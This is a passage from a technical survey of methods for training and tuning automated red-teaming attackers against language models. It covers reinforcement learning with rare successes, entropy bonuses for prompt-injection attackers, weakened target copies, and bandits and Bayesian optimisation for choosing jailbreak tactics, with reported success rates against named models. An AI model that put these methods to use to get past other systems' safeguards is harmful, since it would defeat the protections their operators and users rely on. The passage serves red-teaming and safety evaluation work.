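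So baselines are worth having, but they don't solve the problem of rare successes. At a 4% success rate, 10,000 episodes produce about 400 successes, and the gradient depends almost entirely on those 400. To do much better, a team needs more successes or a way to learn from the failures.

### Are hard goals at a disadvantage?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that in informative groups, the group-relative estimate of the advantage is too low on average for hard goals, whose real success probability p is below one half, and too high for easy goals, whose p is above it. They define the true advantage as the reward minus p.

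The cause is selection. A group on a hard goal is informative only if at least one attack succeeds, so its average overstates p. With p = 4% and K = 12, the average success rate within informative groups is 10.3%. On average, a success in these groups gets an advantage of 0.88 when it should get 0.96, and a failure gets −0.10 when it should get −0.04. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct this. With the true probability of 4%, a success should get a standardised advantage of 4.9, but a single success in a group of twelve gets 3.3.

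The paper's title overstates the problem, though. Yang and colleagues themselves say that the error averages to zero over all groups, including the uninformative ones. Failures on hard goals get too large a penalty in informative groups and none in the rest. The shortfall for successes is the same 8% that comes from including an attack's own reward in the average. An update that only subtracts the group average therefore has the correct expected direction for both hard and easy goals. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the direction because it gives goals with rare successes more weight than the plain success rate would. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits this division.

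Yang and colleagues correct the bias by comparing each group's success rate with a running average over earlier batches and giving extra weight to successes on goals that look harder than average. Across three models and three training methods, this raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points. A red team could easily get the opposite effect. If the running average is 4%, even a group with one success in twelve has a rate of 8.3% and looks easier than average, so the correction would reduce the weight of successes in every informative group.

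### More goals or more attempts

A fixed budget can buy many attempts at a few goals or a few attempts at many goals. The table shows how many informative groups the invented pipeline's $5,000 would buy.

| Attempts per goal | Groups | Informative, if every goal has a 4% chance | Informative, if 14% of goals have a 29% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 377 | 255 |
| 12 | 833 | 323 | 113 |
| 48 | 208 | 179 | 29 |

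Smaller groups do better in both columns, and their advantage is much larger when difficulty varies. A group of 48 attempts at a hopeless goal wastes $24, compared with $2 for a group of four. Larger groups do give a more accurate baseline. A leave-one-out baseline makes the squared weights a third larger than a perfect baseline would when K = 4, and 9% larger when K = 12. Going beyond 12 attempts per goal helps little, unless the team has only a few goals and needs to find some way of achieving each one. Group size doesn't add bias if the goals are a fair sample.

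### Using old episodes again

When successes are scarce, it is tempting to train on the old ones again. Importance weighting makes this correct on average. It gives each old attack the ratio from PPO, w = π_θ(a) / π_old(a), as its weight, and then

E_old[ w · r · ∇log π_θ(a) ] = Σ_a π_old(a) · w · E[r | a] · ∇log π_θ(a) = ∇V(θ)

because π_old cancels. The only requirement is that the older policy could have written every attack that the new one can.

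However, the weights can vary widely because w for a whole attack is a product over its tokens. If each token in a 100-token attack has become 2% more probable, w is about 7.2. In a batch with one such attack and eleven with a weight of 1, the average is about as noisy as an average of five equally weighted attacks. PPO's clipping keeps w within limits but introduces some bias. Liu and colleagues at the bank avoid the problem by discarding each batch after one pass.

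Reusing old episodes works much better for a small table of settings. In the earlier example, one update raised the probability of a turn count from 33% to 44%, so old episodes with that turn count get a weight of only 1.3. A team can use the same log of episodes for many such updates, as long as the target hasn't changed.

### Training against a strong defence

A strong defence can push success rates so low that these remedies hardly matter. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a prompt-injection attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. Training made ten passes over 100 question-answering tasks with groups of 15 attacks. Those 15,000 target calls would cost $7,500 at the invented pipeline's price. With standard GRPO, the attacker succeeded in only 5% of single attempts, averaged over 13 sets of test tasks.

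Yin and colleagues trace the failure to two problems. First, when very few attacks succeed, training reinforces the particular wording of those few. The attacker model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, then falls. As its attacks become more alike, it is less likely to find a different approach, and learning stops before it finds anything that works broadly. Second, even if the attacks stay varied, the rare successes have too little influence on each update.

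They argue that the usual KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse because, although it encourages variety, it also pulls the attacker model back towards the original model, which has no skill at attacking. They replaced it with the bonus for varied word choices mentioned earlier. The bonus applies only while entropy is below a cap, because an unlimited bonus would turn the attacks into gibberish. Its weight falls from 0.01 to 0.001 as the average reward rises from 0 to 0.5. For the other problem, they multiply the advantages of successes by a factor that falls from 5 to 1 over the same range, and leave the advantages of failures unchanged.

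| Version | Success rate of single attempts |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight for successes only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The bonus for varied attacks produced most of the improvement. Giving successes extra weight added little on its own, presumably because there were hardly any, but it added 30 points once the bonus was in place.

It is less clear why the extra weight helps. Yin and colleagues say that failures otherwise outweigh the successes, but advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so one success among 15 attacks already counts for as much as the 14 failures together. With yes-or-no rewards, multiplying the success's advantage by a fixed factor is equivalent to scaling up the reward and lowering the baseline, which makes the expected gradient larger without changing its direction. The factor therefore acts much like a larger step size on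 hard goals. A higher learning rate might have achieved some of the same gain, but the four versions above don't test that. The entropy bonus does change the objective, since it rewards variety whether or not the attacks work.

A common alternative is to discard uninformative groups and draw new ones until the batch is full, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. Yin and colleagues point out that this fails when nearly every group is uninformative. At a success rate of 0.1%, the invented pipeline would spend about $500 to get one informative group of twelve.

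More varied training tasks also helped. With 300 tasks from three sources, the success rate rose from 87% to 99%. On AgentDojo, which tests agents that handle email, banking and travel, adding training tasks from a second benchmark raised the success rate against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%. The added tasks increased both variety and volume, so it's unclear which one mattered.

### Easier goals and weaker targets

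Another way to get more successes is to start with goals that the attacker model can already achieve. At p = 25%, 97% of groups of twelve are informative, and each costs $6.20. The bank's loop does this by moving from detailed goals to vaguer ones.

A curriculum changes the population of goals, so early updates correctly estimate the gradient of an objective that differs from the intended one. This does no lasting harm if training ends on the goals that matter and the skills learned early carry over to them. The bank hasn't published a comparison of training with and without its curriculum, so we don't know whether those skills carry over.

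Yin and colleagues object that easy goals may not exist, because a strong defence makes every goal hard. The remaining option is to use an easier target. RL-Hammer, one of the prompt-injection attackers described earlier, trains against an undefended model alongside the defended one. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it needed twice as many training calls as PISmith and succeeded in 48% of single attempts, compared with 87% for PISmith. On the hardest set of tasks, which had long documents and an instruction to output only the answer, RL-Hammer succeeded in 1% and PISmith in 61%. Attacks that work on an undefended model may be of little use against a defended one.

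Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, use a target somewhere in between. They fine-tune a copy of the original target on harmful answers until it is weaker but still resembles the original. The reward is 0 if an attack fails on the copy, 1 if it succeeds only on the copy, and 2 if it succeeds on both. They call this progressive reward tracking.

The copy must be neither too strong nor too weak. To choose it, the team fine-tunes a series of ever weaker copies and looks for reversals, where a prompt works on one copy but fails on a weaker one. Frequent reversals suggest that the fine-tuning has damaged the copy in ways largely unrelated to the original's defences. The team uses the last copy before reversals become much more frequent.

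AUTO-RT also stops bad episodes early. One model writes a general strategy and another applies it to a particular request. Before sending anything to the target, the pipeline checks that the strategy differs from earlier ones and that the rewritten request still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the episode ends with a penalty. This saves the calls to the target and judge, and prevents the attacker model from earning reward for novelty while drifting from the goal. In theory, if the penalty is large enough, the best policy is the same as in the original problem, where the checks are constraints.

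The team tested each part on ten targets. The averages below are calculated from its results.

| Training method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 18.1% |
| With early termination | 20.7% |
| With the weakened copy | 26.0% |
| With both | 36.0% |

Each rate covers the 100 strategies that scored highest on the test goals. Choosing strategies by the scores the table reports inflates all four numbers and probably favours methods whose strategies vary most in quality. The gains were also uneven, with the rate rising from 6% to 48% on Gemma 2 2B but only from 14.6% to 15.0% on Llama 3 8B.

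The method needs the target's weights for fine-tuning. For targets whose weights are private, the team instead weakened the model with examples in its prompt. This variant had a success rate of 14% to 15% on two models of about 70 billion weights, compared with about 5% for plain PPO.

### Credit for partial progress

Testing on a weakened copy of the target gives partial credit to attacks that fail on the real one. The bank's graded score gives partial credit for partial answers, and its staged reward would give it for getting past an input filter. With such rewards, most groups contain differences in reward to learn from even when no attempt succeeds.

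Partial credit adds no bias if the credit for an attack equals the probability that the attack succeeds, because replacing the yes-or-no result with that probability leaves the expected reward unchanged. The replacement also reduces the reward's variance. But there is no particular reason to expect a judge's grade for a half-helpful answer to equal that probability. If it doesn't, training raises the average grade but may not raise the success rate.

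Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, divide the credit more finely. At each turn of the attacker's conversation with the target, a high-level policy picks one of ten templates, such as a persona to adopt or a request for clarification, and a low-level policy writes the message token by token. A critic estimates the value of later turns, so an early message can get credit for a success that comes much later. The reward for a turn is the harmfulness of the target's reply, as rated by a guard model, minus that of the attacker's message.

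To assign credit within a message, they mask one token, recompute the reward and count the drop as that token's contribution. They also mask pairs of tokens, because if two words both give away the intent, hiding only one barely changes the reward. They reuse the target's original reply, so the calculation needs no extra target calls. But this measures how much a token affected the guard model's rating, which may differ from how much it influenced the target.

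The attacker got a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B within 30 turns on 97% of goals with templates and 35% with blank templates. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 43.5% and 12.5%. Blanking the templates removes both their text and the learned choice among them, so the gap doesn't show that the high-level policy learned much. Choosing templates at random would have been a better comparison. The token-level reward beat simpler schemes, such as spreading the reward evenly over the message, but Belaire and colleagues show this only in training curves.

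With all these rewards, the attacker model may learn to make partial progress that never becomes a success. Suppose a success earns 1 and partial progress earns h. The invented pipeline's current attacks earn an average of 0.04 if their failures make no progress, so once h exceeds 0.04, training favours an attack that always makes partial progress and never succeeds. When advantages are standardised, even a tiny h doesn't prevent this, unless the team adds a constant to the standard deviation, as the bank does.

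Potential-based shaping is a kind of partial credit that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a value φ to every stage of a conversation, with φ = 0 once the episode is over, and adds the change in φ to each turn's reward. Over a whole episode the changes add up to −φ(start), which is the same for every attack on that goal, so the ranking of attacks doesn't change. The attacker model gets feedback sooner but keeps no credit for stopping halfway. The method doesn't help with single-message attacks, because it only adds a constant to every reward.

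Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AUTO-RT's reward isn't potential-based, and their results support the objection to such rewards. When they weakened the copy of the target beyond the point chosen by their rule, attacks succeeded more often against the copy but did no better against the real target. With a well-chosen copy, partial credit helped a great deal on some targets and hardly at all on others. A team that uses partial credit should therefore count full successes separately and choose the final attacker by that count.

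### Comparing two settings with the same luck

Some of the noise matters only when a team compares two settings, and there it can cancel. The variance of a difference between two scores is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y)

so anything that makes both settings succeed and fail together makes the comparison more precise. It adds no bias, because each setting's own average stays the same. Sharing goals, as calculated earlier, still leaves about 450 episodes per setting to tell 4% from 8%. Sharing the random seeds, the numbers that determine which words a model picks, could do more. If every success under the 4% setting were also a success under the 8% setting, about 190 episodes each would be enough.

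Sharing a random seed rarely helps this much with language models, because the two conversations diverge once one word differs. A commercial target may not let the user fix the seed either. The method works best when the settings differ only late in an episode. To compare a limit of five turns with a limit of ten, the team can run ten turns and check whether the attack had already succeeded by the fifth, provided the attacker model doesn't know the limit. Both settings then use the same set of episodes, with identical random variation in the first five turns.

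## Choosing among attacks with bandits and Bayesian optimisation

Shared episodes help a team compare two settings. With ten attack styles, or a dozen settings with several options each, the team also has to decide which ones to try next and how often. A policy gradient can make these decisions, but it stores only a probability for each option, not how much evidence is behind it. In the earlier example with three turn counts, one success raised an option's probability from 33% to 44%, and the increase would have been just as large if the team had already run that option a thousand times.

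A team can easily keep such a record for ten attack styles at $0.50 an episode, though not for every possible value of an attacker model's weights. The team can store every score, fit a statistical model that estimates each style's success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate, and use both to pick the next episode. Fitting a small model takes seconds, so it is worthwhile if it saves even a few episodes. As before, we assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

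### Bandit rules

The simplest model treats the options as separate. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with different unknown payouts. Each option is an arm, and each episode tries one arm. Ziakas and colleagues use the standard measure of performance, the regret:

regret = T · μ* − expected total reward over T episodes

Here μ* is the success rate of the best arm. Regret is high if the optimiser keeps running bad arms or settles early on an arm that scored well by chance.

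The ε-greedy rule runs the arm with the best average so far, except that with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, runs the arm with the highest value of

m_k + c · √(ln t / n_k)

where m_k is the arm's average reward, n_k is the number of episodes it has had, t is the total number of episodes and c is a constant, often √2. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an arm gets more episodes, so a neglected arm eventually gets another try.

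This bonus is far too large when successes are rare. Two arms with 20 episodes each get a bonus of √2 · √(ln 40 / 20), or 61 percentage points, while their success rates are only a few percent. The formula has to work for any reward between 0 and 1, so it allows for a variance of up to 0.25, but an outcome with a 4% chance has a variance of only 0.0384. If one arm succeeds 4% of the time and another 8%, UCB with c = √2 would run roughly 2,300 of the invented pipeline's 10,000 episodes on the worse arm. A smaller c would reduce that number, but someone would have to choose its value.

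Thompson sampling avoids this by modelling each arm's success rate directly with a Beta distribution. The distribution starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) after s successes and f failures. For each new episode, Thompson sampling draws one random rate from each arm's distribution and runs the arm with the highest draw.

Take an arm with 2 successes in 20 episodes. Its distribution is Beta(3, 19), with a mean of 3/22, or 13.6%, and a 95% range from 3% to 30%. A second arm with no successes in 20 episodes has Beta(1, 21). The probability that the second arm gets the higher draw is

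(19 · 20 · 21) / (40 · 41 · 42) ≈ 12%

So the unsuccessful arm still gets about one episode in eight, which seems reasonable when the evidence against it is two successes elsewhere.

The mean of 13.6% is higher than the observed 10% because Beta(1, 1) acts like one extra success and one extra failure. A team that expects most settings to succeed about 4% of the time could start from Beta(1, 24), which has a mean of 4%. The same 20 episodes then give Beta(3, 42), with a mean of only 6.7%, because with so few successes the starting distribution matters almost as much as the data.

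A team that knows nothing about a target may do better to start by trying all attack strategies equally. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes three ways of allocating attack strategies in a competition against unfamiliar defenders: even cycling, ε-greedy and UCB. The RedTWIZ team watched how the strategies performed before committing to one of these allocation methods for the tournament.

### The price of a small gap

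No rule can get round the number of episodes it takes to tell two arms apart. If the true rates differ by Δ and single outcomes have variances v₁ and v₂, the earlier sample-size formula requires, for each arm,

n = 2.8² · (v₁ + v₂) / Δ²

The number of episodes needed is therefore proportional to one over the squared gap. Telling 4% from 8% took 549 episodes per arm, but telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700. The invented pipeline's budget wouldn't cover even one comparison of that size.

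A bandit rule can limit the reward lost when the gap Δ between two arms' expected rewards is small. The number of episodes in which a good rule picks the worse arm grows roughly as 1/Δ², but each one loses only Δ in expected reward, so the total loss grows as 1/Δ. If two arms are nearly equal, it hardly matters which one the pipeline runs. The difference matters more to a team that only wants to name the best arm at the end, a separate problem called best-arm identification.

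The number of episodes needed also grows with the number of arms. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) uses bandits to choose among 70 published attacks. At 549 episodes each, 70 arms would take about 38,000 episodes. The paper's evaluations covered 15 models and about 12 million judged responses, which would cost $6 million at the invented pipeline's price. On models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, its attack had a success rate around 40% higher than the single attack that was strongest on average. The method also adjusts the wording of the requests, so the bandit may account for only part of the gain.

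### Ten attack styles

In Red-Bandit, the arms are the ten adapters described earlier, one for each attack style. Ziakas and colleagues trained the adapters without running any target. During training, an attack received a reward of 1 if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled the attack's own text unsafe. After training, the bandit rule picks an adapter, the adapter writes an attack on the target, and a smaller Llama Guard model scores the target's reply as 1 or 0, which is the arm's reward.

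The main test used 104 goals and allowed one or ten attempts at each. A reply counted as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The strongest earlier method was usually Atoxia, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Ziakas and colleagues took its figures from the Atoxia paper. The table gives the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Target | Atoxia, 1 attempt | Red-Bandit with UCB, 1 attempt | Atoxia, 10 attempts | Red-Bandit with UCB, 10 attempts |
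|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.1% | 70.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 82.7% | 63.5% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.3% | 33.7% | 41.4% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 29.8% | 82.4% | 93.3% |

On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, Red-Bandit with UCB and 20 attempts succeeded on 85% of goals against Llama 2 7B. The best of four older methods reached 20%.

These results are good, but the bandit may not be responsible for them. Ten attempts in different styles would beat ten similar attempts even if the styles were chosen at random. Ziakas and colleagues compared the bandit with random choice on Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per goal. With the trained adapters, random choice succeeded on 55.8% of goals and the bandit on 58.7%, a difference of three goals out of 104. The bandit helped more when an untrained model wrote the attacks, raising the success rate from 38.5% to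 50.9%.

The small gain isn't surprising, because one attempt at each of 104 goals gives only about ten episodes per arm if the rule spreads them evenly. At success rates near one half, the formula above implies that this many episodes can reliably separate two arms only if they differ by about 60 percentage points or more.

Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit as a diagnostic tool, arguing that the styles it picks most often reveal a target's weaknesses. But when they ran both UCB and ε-greedy on four targets, the most-used style was the same for only one target. Against GPT-4o, UCB used historical scenarios most, at 24% of attempts, while ε-greedy used slang in 46%. Perhaps several styles worked about equally well, or ε-greedy kept choosing one that had succeeded early by luck. In both cases, how often a rule picked a style is weak evidence about the target, so a team that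 wants a diagnosis should report each style's success rate and number of episodes.

### Combinations of ingredients

Keeping separate counts for each arm doesn't help when there are more arms than episodes. WildTeaming, an earlier red-teaming system, has 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for disguising them. It combines requests and tactics at random and asks an attacker model to write the attack. There are already 672 million ways to pair one request with one tactic, so almost no pair would be tried twice.

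A contextual bandit handles this by predicting the reward from features of the arm or the situation, so each episode also provides information about similar arms. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, use one to choose among WildTeaming's combinations. A language model converts each request and each tactic into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The system then compresses each embedding to ten numbers. A small neural network with 2,201 weights uses the 20 numbers for a combination to predict whether the attack will succeed.

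For each episode, the system samples 500 random combinations. The network gives each one a predicted reward and a variance. Using a version of Thompson sampling, the system then draws a random value from each prediction and runs the combination with the highest value. The attacker model writes the attack, the target answers, and Llama Guard 2 returns 1 or 0. The network then takes one training step on all the results so far. A combination that succeeds can't be used again, so the system has to find others like it.

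The variance for a combination is

σ² = λ · gᵀ U⁻¹ g

where g lists how strongly each weight affects the network's prediction for that combination. The matrix U starts as λ times the identity matrix and grows by g gᵀ after each episode, so the variance falls for combinations that resemble earlier ones. The constant λ sets how fast it falls. With a single weight and g = 1, ten episodes reduce the variance from 1 to 0.09 if λ = 1, and to 0.001 if λ = 0.01. A small λ therefore makes the system settle sooner on what has worked.

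Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes against each of three targets, once with random combinations, once with λ = 1 and once with a small λ (0.1 for Mistral 7B and 0.01 for the Llama models). The success rates are the shares of episodes in which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Random | Bandit, λ = 1 | Bandit, small λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
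| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The gains are large, but the bandit chooses the request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its score by picking requests that the target is more willing to answer. It seems to have done this with a small λ on Llama 3 70B, where it had five times as many successes as random choice but only 22% more distinct requests among them (1,052 against 864), with a concentration on medical and health themes. It still used a wide range of tactics. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets guard against particular kinds of request more than particular kinds of tactic. The method is therefore useful for finding out which topics a target handles badly, but a team with a fixed list of goals is likely to gain less from it.

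With λ = 1, the successes were fewer but more varied, covering 1,321 distinct requests. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* says the system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate and covered more requests. The rate more than doubled only with the small λ, while the widest coverage came with λ = 1.

In a further test, on HarmBench, the requests were fixed and the bandit chose only the tactic. It trained for 10,000 episodes on WildTeaming's data, then had up to 150 attempts at each of 400 requests. It eventually succeeded on every request against Mistral 7B and on 93.4% against Llama 3 70B, compared with 97.6% and 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the earlier methods. Help Net Security points out that the figures for other methods come from earlier papers. With 150 attempts, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt is enough to succeed on 93% of requests.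 Zymet and colleagues give no result for 150 attempts with random tactics, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

The learned preferences partly carried over to other targets. A small-λ bandit trained only on Mistral 7B succeeded in 25.4% of episodes against Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45.0% for training on Llama itself. A team whose target is expensive to query could therefore do some of the learning on a cheaper one. Each run took 70 to 120 GPU hours.

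### A model of the settings

A Gaussian process also shares evidence between similar options, and it suits tuning a pipeline's settings because it can work with a few dozen results. Bayesian optimisation fits such a model to the results from the configurations tried so far, uses a formula called an acquisition rule to choose the next configuration, runs it, and repeats.

The Gaussian process treats the true success rates of all configurations as draws from a joint normal distribution. It needs an expected rate m and a function k(c, c′) that gives the covariance between the rates of two configurations. The covariance is high when the configurations are similar, such as five turns and six turns with everything else equal. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) gives the usual way to include noise. The score of configuration i is y_i = f(c_i) + ε_i, where f is the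 true rate and ε_i is normal noise with variance τ_i². The estimate and its variance for any configuration c are then

μ(c) = m + kᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(c) = k(c, c) − kᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ k

K holds the covariances among the tried configurations, k holds those between c and each tried configuration, and N has the noise variances τ_i² on its diagonal.

Suppose the team running the invented pipeline expects success rates of about 4%, give or take 2 points, and its first configuration succeeds in 8 of 100 episodes. The noise variance is 0.0384/100 = 0.000384 and the prior variance is 0.02² = 0.0004. The estimate moves 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.000384), or 51%, of the way from 4% to 8%, which gives 6.0% with an uncertainty of 1.4 points. For an untried configuration whose rate has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, the estimate rises half as far, to 5.0%, with an uncertainty of 1.9 points. Without the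 noise term N, the model would estimate the first configuration's rate as exactly 8%, with no uncertainty.

When successes are rare, a configuration may have none in 20 episodes. If the team computes the noise variance from each configuration's own score, that configuration gets a variance of zero, and the model predicts with certainty that it will never work. Computing the variance from the average success rate across configurations avoids this.

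The best-known acquisition rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat a reference rate f*, counting a shortfall as zero:

EI(c) = E[ max(f(c) − f*, 0) ] = (μ − f*) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. With f* = 6.0%, the similar configuration has an expected improvement of 0.34 points. An unrelated one, still at 4% give or take 2 points, has 0.16. The rule prefers the similar one, but enough uncertainty could tip the choice the other way.

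### The score to beat

When scores are exact, f* is the best score so far, but when they are noisy, that score is probably too high. If 20 configurations all have a true rate of 4% and each gets 100 episodes, the best score among them averages about 8%. Using 8% as the reference in the example cuts the similar configuration's expected improvement from 0.34 points to 0.04. Rerunning the lucky configuration would correct the model's estimate of it but wouldn't remove the old record, which can only rise as the search goes on.

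*Regret Bounds for Expected Improvement Algorithms in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2022) calls such a reference brittle and uses the model's highest estimate among the tried configurations, which is 6.0% in the example. Another version uses the highest estimate over all configurations, including untried ones. *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses a deliberately optimistic estimate of the best rate, which makes the rule's estimates of improvement more conservative.

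The model's estimate is a better reference, but the formula still treats it as a known number. As a result, rerunning the current best configuration has an expected improvement of 0.56 points, more than either alternative, even though a configuration can't improve on itself. *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023) fixes this by treating the true rate of the current best as unknown too. The improvement is then the difference between two uncertain rates, which is exactly zero when the current best is compared with itself.

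That removes the error, but it also removes any reason to retest the leader, which a team may want to do. The knowledge gradient handles this better because it measures how much one more test would raise the highest estimate on average. A retest therefore has value if a bad result could lead the team to switch to another configuration. According to *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, the knowledge gradient was one of the two best methods in a comparison of noisy acquisition rules. The other was augmented expected improvement, which multiplies the expected improvement formula by a factor that favours uncertain configurations.

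Theoretical results also support using model estimates as the reference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, prove upper bounds on total regret when the reference is the best model estimate. When the reference is the best observation, they prove only that either total regret grows more slowly than the number of tests or the best result found converges quickly.

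### Bayesian Red Teaming

Red-teamers first used Bayesian optimisation to choose attacks rather than pipeline settings. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) search a pool of up to a million possible messages to a chatbot for those that get an offensive reply. A classifier scores each reply from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as a success.

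The method begins with 50 random messages. It then fits a Gaussian process that uses the messages' embeddings to measure similarity. Because the time to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of results, the method uses at most 1,000 of them. To choose them, it picks one at random and then repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen, so that the subset covers the whole range.

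Next, it scores every message in the pool by expected improvement on

f(u) − λ · g(u)

where f(u) is the classifier's score for the reply to message u, and g(u) measures how much u overlaps in wording with earlier successes. The method can compute g exactly, so the Gaussian process has to predict only f. In the reference value, Lee and colleagues cap f at 0. Once a reply counts as offensive, an even more offensive one sets no higher bar, and the search looks for more successes instead of the single worst reply.

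The method runs messages in batches of ten. To build a batch, it takes the 200 messages with the highest expected improvement and starts with the top one. It then adds messages from the 200 one at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the batch's covariance matrix the largest determinant. The determinant is small when two messages' scores are highly correlated under the model, so this step avoids filling the batch with near-copies.

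After each batch, the method measures how much the successes overlap and adjusts the weight λ. If the overlap is above a preset limit, it multiplies λ by 1.01. If the overlap is more than one point below the limit, it divides λ by 1.01. The user can therefore state how much repetition is acceptable without guessing what value of λ will achieve it.

A second version also replaces up to three words in each message. One Gaussian process predicts which messages are worth editing, and another predicts which edits will work. The table gives the share of 20,000 queries that succeeded against BlenderBot 3B, an early open chatbot. "Sorted" means sending the messages that the classifier rates most offensive in themselves.

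| Message pool | Random | Sorted | Bayesian | Bayesian, with the messages' own ratings | Bayesian, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 39.1% |
| Generated by OPT-66B | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial dialogues | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 65.2% |

On the Bloom pool, the basic method found about 13 times as many successes as random choice. A competing method that trained a language model on successful messages reached 12.0%, but it first required the chatbot's replies to all one million messages in the pool, so it used about 50 times as many queries. On the two dialogue pools, sorting the messages did as well as the Gaussian process, and most of the improvement came from the edits. A team should try a simple rule like sorting before building a model.

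Lee and colleagues also had people check 500 of the edited version's queries on the ConvAI2 pool. The classifier had marked 224 as successes, and the human raters agreed on 131 of them.

These savings are now mostly of historical interest. BlenderBot predates chatbots with extensive refusal training, and even 20,000 queries would cost $10,000 at the invented pipeline's price. The scores also had little or no noise, because the chatbot always chose the most probable next word, and Lee and colleagues' formulas have no noise term. Their results therefore can't show how well the method works when scores vary from run to run.

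Later work still searches a space of embeddings. *GASP* (2024), which generates suffixes to append to a request, draws on research into Bayesian optimisation in latent spaces, where a network converts text or other discrete objects into continuous numbers. The contextual bandit of Zymet and colleagues can also be seen as a successor, though it uses a small neural network in place of the Gaussian process. Its training time doesn't grow with the cube of the number of results, so it can use all 10,000.

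### Where the methods break down

Sharing evidence works only if new configurations resemble those already tested, and with many settings they seldom do. At 100 episodes per configuration, the invented pipeline's budget covers 100 configurations. If there are twelve settings with three options each, a new configuration chosen at random has only a 32% chance of matching any of those 100 in at least nine settings. Unless most settings turn out not to matter, the model has little relevant evidence to predict from. Zymet and colleagues found something similar with text, where their bandit learned faster when it compressed each embedding to 10 numbers than to 50.

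Similarity between texts is also hard to define. When Zymet and colleagues switched to embeddings from BERT, an older language model whose training doesn't arrange whole sentences by meaning, the bandit learned more slowly and had fewer successes. Even good embeddings may miss differences that affect the target's response. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, changing at most three words often turned a harmless exchange into a successful attack, so messages with similar meanings can get very different scores. This problem applies to the wording of an attacker model's instructions, but not to the number of turns or the temperature.

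When success rates differ by goal, any method that ignores the goal can be overconfident or biased. Suppose an arm gets 20 episodes, ten on each of two goals. With the invented pipeline's variances, its score has a variance of 0.01/2 + 0.0284/20 = 0.0064, about the same as from six episodes on separate goals. A Beta update on 2 successes in 20 treats all 20 episodes as independent, so it is far too confident. Bias can arise if the pipeline moves to the next goal as soon as an attack succeeds, because the arms it tries late in each goal then face mostly hard goals and look worse than they are. Drawing a fresh random goal for every episode solves both problems. A contextual bandit can also learn which attack suits which goal, but only with enough episodes.

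Finally, the target may change during the search, for example if a vendor updates the model or adds a filter. The stored scores then describe the old system, and the more evidence an arm has, the longer a bandit's estimate takes to adjust. The team could discard old results, but a window of the last 500 episodes leaves only 50 for each of ten arms. At a 4% success rate, that gives a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too large to tell 4% from 8%.

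Checking for changes separately is cheaper. The team can keep a set of attacks that succeed about half the time and rerun it at intervals. By the formula above, about 55 episodes per check, costing $27.50, are enough to detect a fall from 50% to 25%. If the rate drops, the team restarts the counts. A patch that blocks only one style of attack may go unnoticed unless the set includes that style.

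## Evolving settings and whole pipelines

Bayesian optimisation needs a rule for how similar two configurations are, and such a rule is hard to write when the settings include prompts or program code. Evolutionary methods don't need one. They change a configuration at random, score the result and favour the changes that scored well. Some of these methods average over many random changes, while others keep only the best-scoring candidate, which makes a lucky score much more harmful.

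### Random changes to numerical settings

An evolution strategy tunes settings that can take any value in a range, such as the attacker model's temperature or the share of attacks that use role play. These settings form a list of numbers θ. The method draws a list of random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution, runs the configuration θ + σε, where the constant σ sets the size of the changes, and records its score F. It tries to raise the average score of configurations sampled this way around θ.

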